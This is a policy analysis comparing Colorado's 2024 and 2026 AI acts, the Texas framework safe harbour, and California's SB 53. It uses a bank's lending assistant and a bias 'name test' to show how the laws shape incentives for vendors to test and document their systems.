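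xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April 2026, the court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement, reports Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general also confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the act that summer.

Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in both the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay of its own AI act.

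### What the 2026 act keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated technology that materially influences decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters made on or after 1 January 2027. It doesn't name any risk framework.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
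| Recognised frameworks | A yardstick for deployers and part of a defence | No role |
| Vendor's documents for the bank | Include how it evaluated the assistant | Evaluations aren't on the list |
| Limitations the vendor must disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Direct notice of important updates | No general duty | Yes, within a reasonable time |
| Human review of a refusal | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
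| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | No general right | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The notice of updates is the most useful addition for the supply chain. The vendor must tell the bank about any change, including one to a model's parameters or default settings, that the vendor should know is likely to affect the assistant's outputs in a way that matters for lending. The bank could then rerun its test with different names when the assistant changes.

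However, the act gives the vendor little reason to find problems. The vendor must disclose *known* limitations but has no duty to look for them, so one that never runs the name test has nothing to disclose about names. The 2024 act was better on this point because it also covered limitations that a developer could reasonably foresee.

Discrimination lawsuits may supply some of the missing pressure. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their share, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. A developer that expects to bear part of the cost therefore has a reason to test. Complying with the 2026 act is not a defence in these lawsuits.

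The definition of a developer now includes anyone who makes a component for use in such a system, which could cover a company that supplies a model for lending. But it excludes a company that has no actual knowledge that its component is in the system, which may discourage model companies from asking what their customers are building. Only deployers receive the documents, so the vendor has no clear right to any of them.

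The act excludes tools that only summarise information for human review, so it probably wouldn't apply if the bank limited the assistant to summaries. That would be an easy way to comply, although a summary can still influence an officer's decision.

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October 2026 and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

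The start date could still change. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay it. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the case was still going in October. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date.

### The Texas safe harbour

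Texas law still rewards companies for using a framework, a reward that Colorado has dropped. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't.

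Under the safe harbour in section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile". Instead of the NIST profile, the defendant can rely on "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

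The Texas statute names the Generative AI Profile rather than the whole NIST AI RMF, though the whole framework should qualify under the second option. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* mentions only a recognised framework, which is accurate but leaves out the profile. The choice of profile is slightly strange, since the act also covers non-generative AI systems, such as conventional credit-scoring models.

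A company needs a framework for protection only if it finds the violation through internal review. If it learns of the violation from feedback, from testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines, it is protected without one. Running the name test would probably count as testing, so the framework adds little protection for a vendor that runs it.

Unlike Colorado's 2024 defence, the Texas text doesn't require the company to cure the violation. A vendor could in theory discover deliberate discrimination, leave it in place through the 60-day notice period, and still claim the safe harbour. A court might well refuse to read the statute that way.

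The safe harbour may hardly matter for the lending assistant. The bank's name test gave good evidence of a biased effect, but in Texas a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove intent. A federally insured bank also complies with the discrimination section if it follows all banking laws. The safe harbour would therefore mainly help the vendor, and mainly if somebody there had meant to discriminate.

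### When NIST changes the text

The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so NIST, a federal agency, can change the conditions of a state defence. This keeps the law up to date without new legislation. If NIST adds advice on AI agents, Texas companies that rely on the profile will have to consider it.

The drawback is that companies can lose protection without changing anything. Suppose NIST publishes a new profile on 1 March, and a vendor's internal review finds a violation on 10 March. The vendor may have followed the old profile carefully, but the statute has no transition period, whereas Ohio gives companies a year. The statute also doesn't specify whether the relevant version is the one in force when the violation happened, when the vendor found it, or when the attorney general sued.

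A revision can also reduce what companies must do. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the main framework. If NIST made the same change to the profile, a Texas company could stop addressing misinformation and keep its defence, without a vote by the Texas legislature. NIST might also change the title, now that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Lawyers could then argue about whether the new document is a version of the old one.

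The second option reduces these problems, because a company can rely on ISO/IEC 42001 instead. Companies that want stable requirements may prefer it, since ISO standards usually change slowly.

### Proving substantial compliance

The profile has just over 200 suggested actions and no pass mark, and the Texas act doesn't define "substantially". The vendor would have to produce evidence that it had substantially followed a set of suggestions.

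Counting actions is a poor approach because some are more relevant to a violation than others. Suppose the vendor decides that 70 of 200 actions don't apply, mostly because they concern weapons or abusive images and are the model company's responsibility. It has records for 110 of the remaining 130, or 85%. If the missing 20 include independent bias tests and checks after model updates, the vendor skipped the work that could have caught the violation. Another vendor with records for 80 actions might have done all of that work.

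A more convincing file would start from the assistant's main risks. For each relevant action, the vendor could show who did it, when, what they found and what changed as a result. The vendor could also give a reason for each action it left out, much like the Statement of Applicability in ISO/IEC 42001. Records from before the violation should count for more than a policy the vendor wrote after the attorney general's letter arrived.

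An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be easier to present, because an outside auditor has already checked the company against written requirements. But a court that accepted the certificate alone could protect a vendor that had never run the name test.

After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can check such documents by demanding a company's performance metrics, known limitations and a description of its monitoring. If a vendor claims to monitor for bias but has no metric for it, the claim will look weak.

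### California's duty to explain

California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Summaries of this law also differ on what it requires. Brookings writes that frameworks "must show alignment with national and international standards". The California Governor's Office (2025) describes a duty to explain how the company has incorporated such standards. The legislature's digest describes a weaker duty, to explain how the developer "approaches" incorporating them. On that reading, a developer could comply by disclosing that it made little use of the NIST AI RMF.

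Even so, a duty to explain makes it harder for a developer to cite a standard just for appearance. If a developer writes that it follows the NIST AI RMF, readers can check whether its published framework includes independent testing, and the state can fine the developer for breaking that framework. In Texas, by contrast, a company can keep its use of a framework private until it needs a defence.

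Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies turn good industry practice into mandatory standards. That would address the lack of a minimum standard but give up much of the flexibility that makes voluntary frameworks attractive.

SB 53 does not help the refused loan applicant because it addresses catastrophic risks, which, according to Brookings, involve more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The model company could publish an excellent framework without considering discrimination.

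### Incentives and paperwork

Byte Back (2024), a legal blog, explains that Colorado's drafters designed the presumption and the defence to encourage companies to reduce risks early. This reasoning is most convincing for testing. A company that looks for discrimination may create evidence against itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise the vendor not to run the name test. A defence for companies that find and fix their own violations gives the lawyer less reason to say so. But the Texas safe harbour covers only the state's case under this act, and the same test results could still support a claim under federal credit law.

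The size of the reward matters too. If the vendor estimates a 1% chance each year of a single $200,000 penalty, removing that risk is worth about $2,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for much testing. If a court instead counted 80 refused applicants as 80 incurable violations, the minimum penalty would be $6.4 million, and removing the same 1% risk would be worth $64,000 a year. Both figures overstate the value of a framework in Texas, since the vendor could also protect itself by testing.

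Companies may document a framework without doing the work it describes. One vendor might have a policy for every action in the profile but never have tested the assistant with different names. Another, with 20 employees and no framework, might rerun that test after every update. The second vendor is doing more for applicants. If its test uncovered a violation, Texas law would protect it, but Colorado's 2024 defence would also have required it to follow a recognised framework. Colorado's defence was better in another way, because it required the vendor to fix what it found.

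Legislators could combine the better parts of the Colorado and Texas laws by protecting companies that test, fix what they find and warn their customers, whether or not they follow a named framework. Companies could then use the framework as advice on how to test. A court would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough, but that is more directly related to the harm than whether a company substantially followed 200 suggestions.

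Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so it can't show whether the legal reward works. Some companies probably prepared for it. The certification firm Schellman (2025) published advice with a consulting firm on using ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF to get ready. The advice shows that certifiers saw a market, but not that companies changed how they built or used AI.

Much of the Texas act's effect, if any, would be hard to see. The act doesn't require the attorney general to publish complaints, notices or cures, and a company that fixes a problem within 60 days never has to prove its defence in court. Companies also had a reason to wait before investing in compliance. When the governor signed the bill, his office noted that a federal bill then under discussion would bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

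A survey could compare vendors before and after 2026, including what they test and how often, but national vendors probably use the same practices in every state, which leaves few good comparison groups. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the state brought against developers and deployers and how many failed to fix violations in time. Those figures won't measure the effect of rewarding the use of frameworks, because Colorado no longer rewards it.
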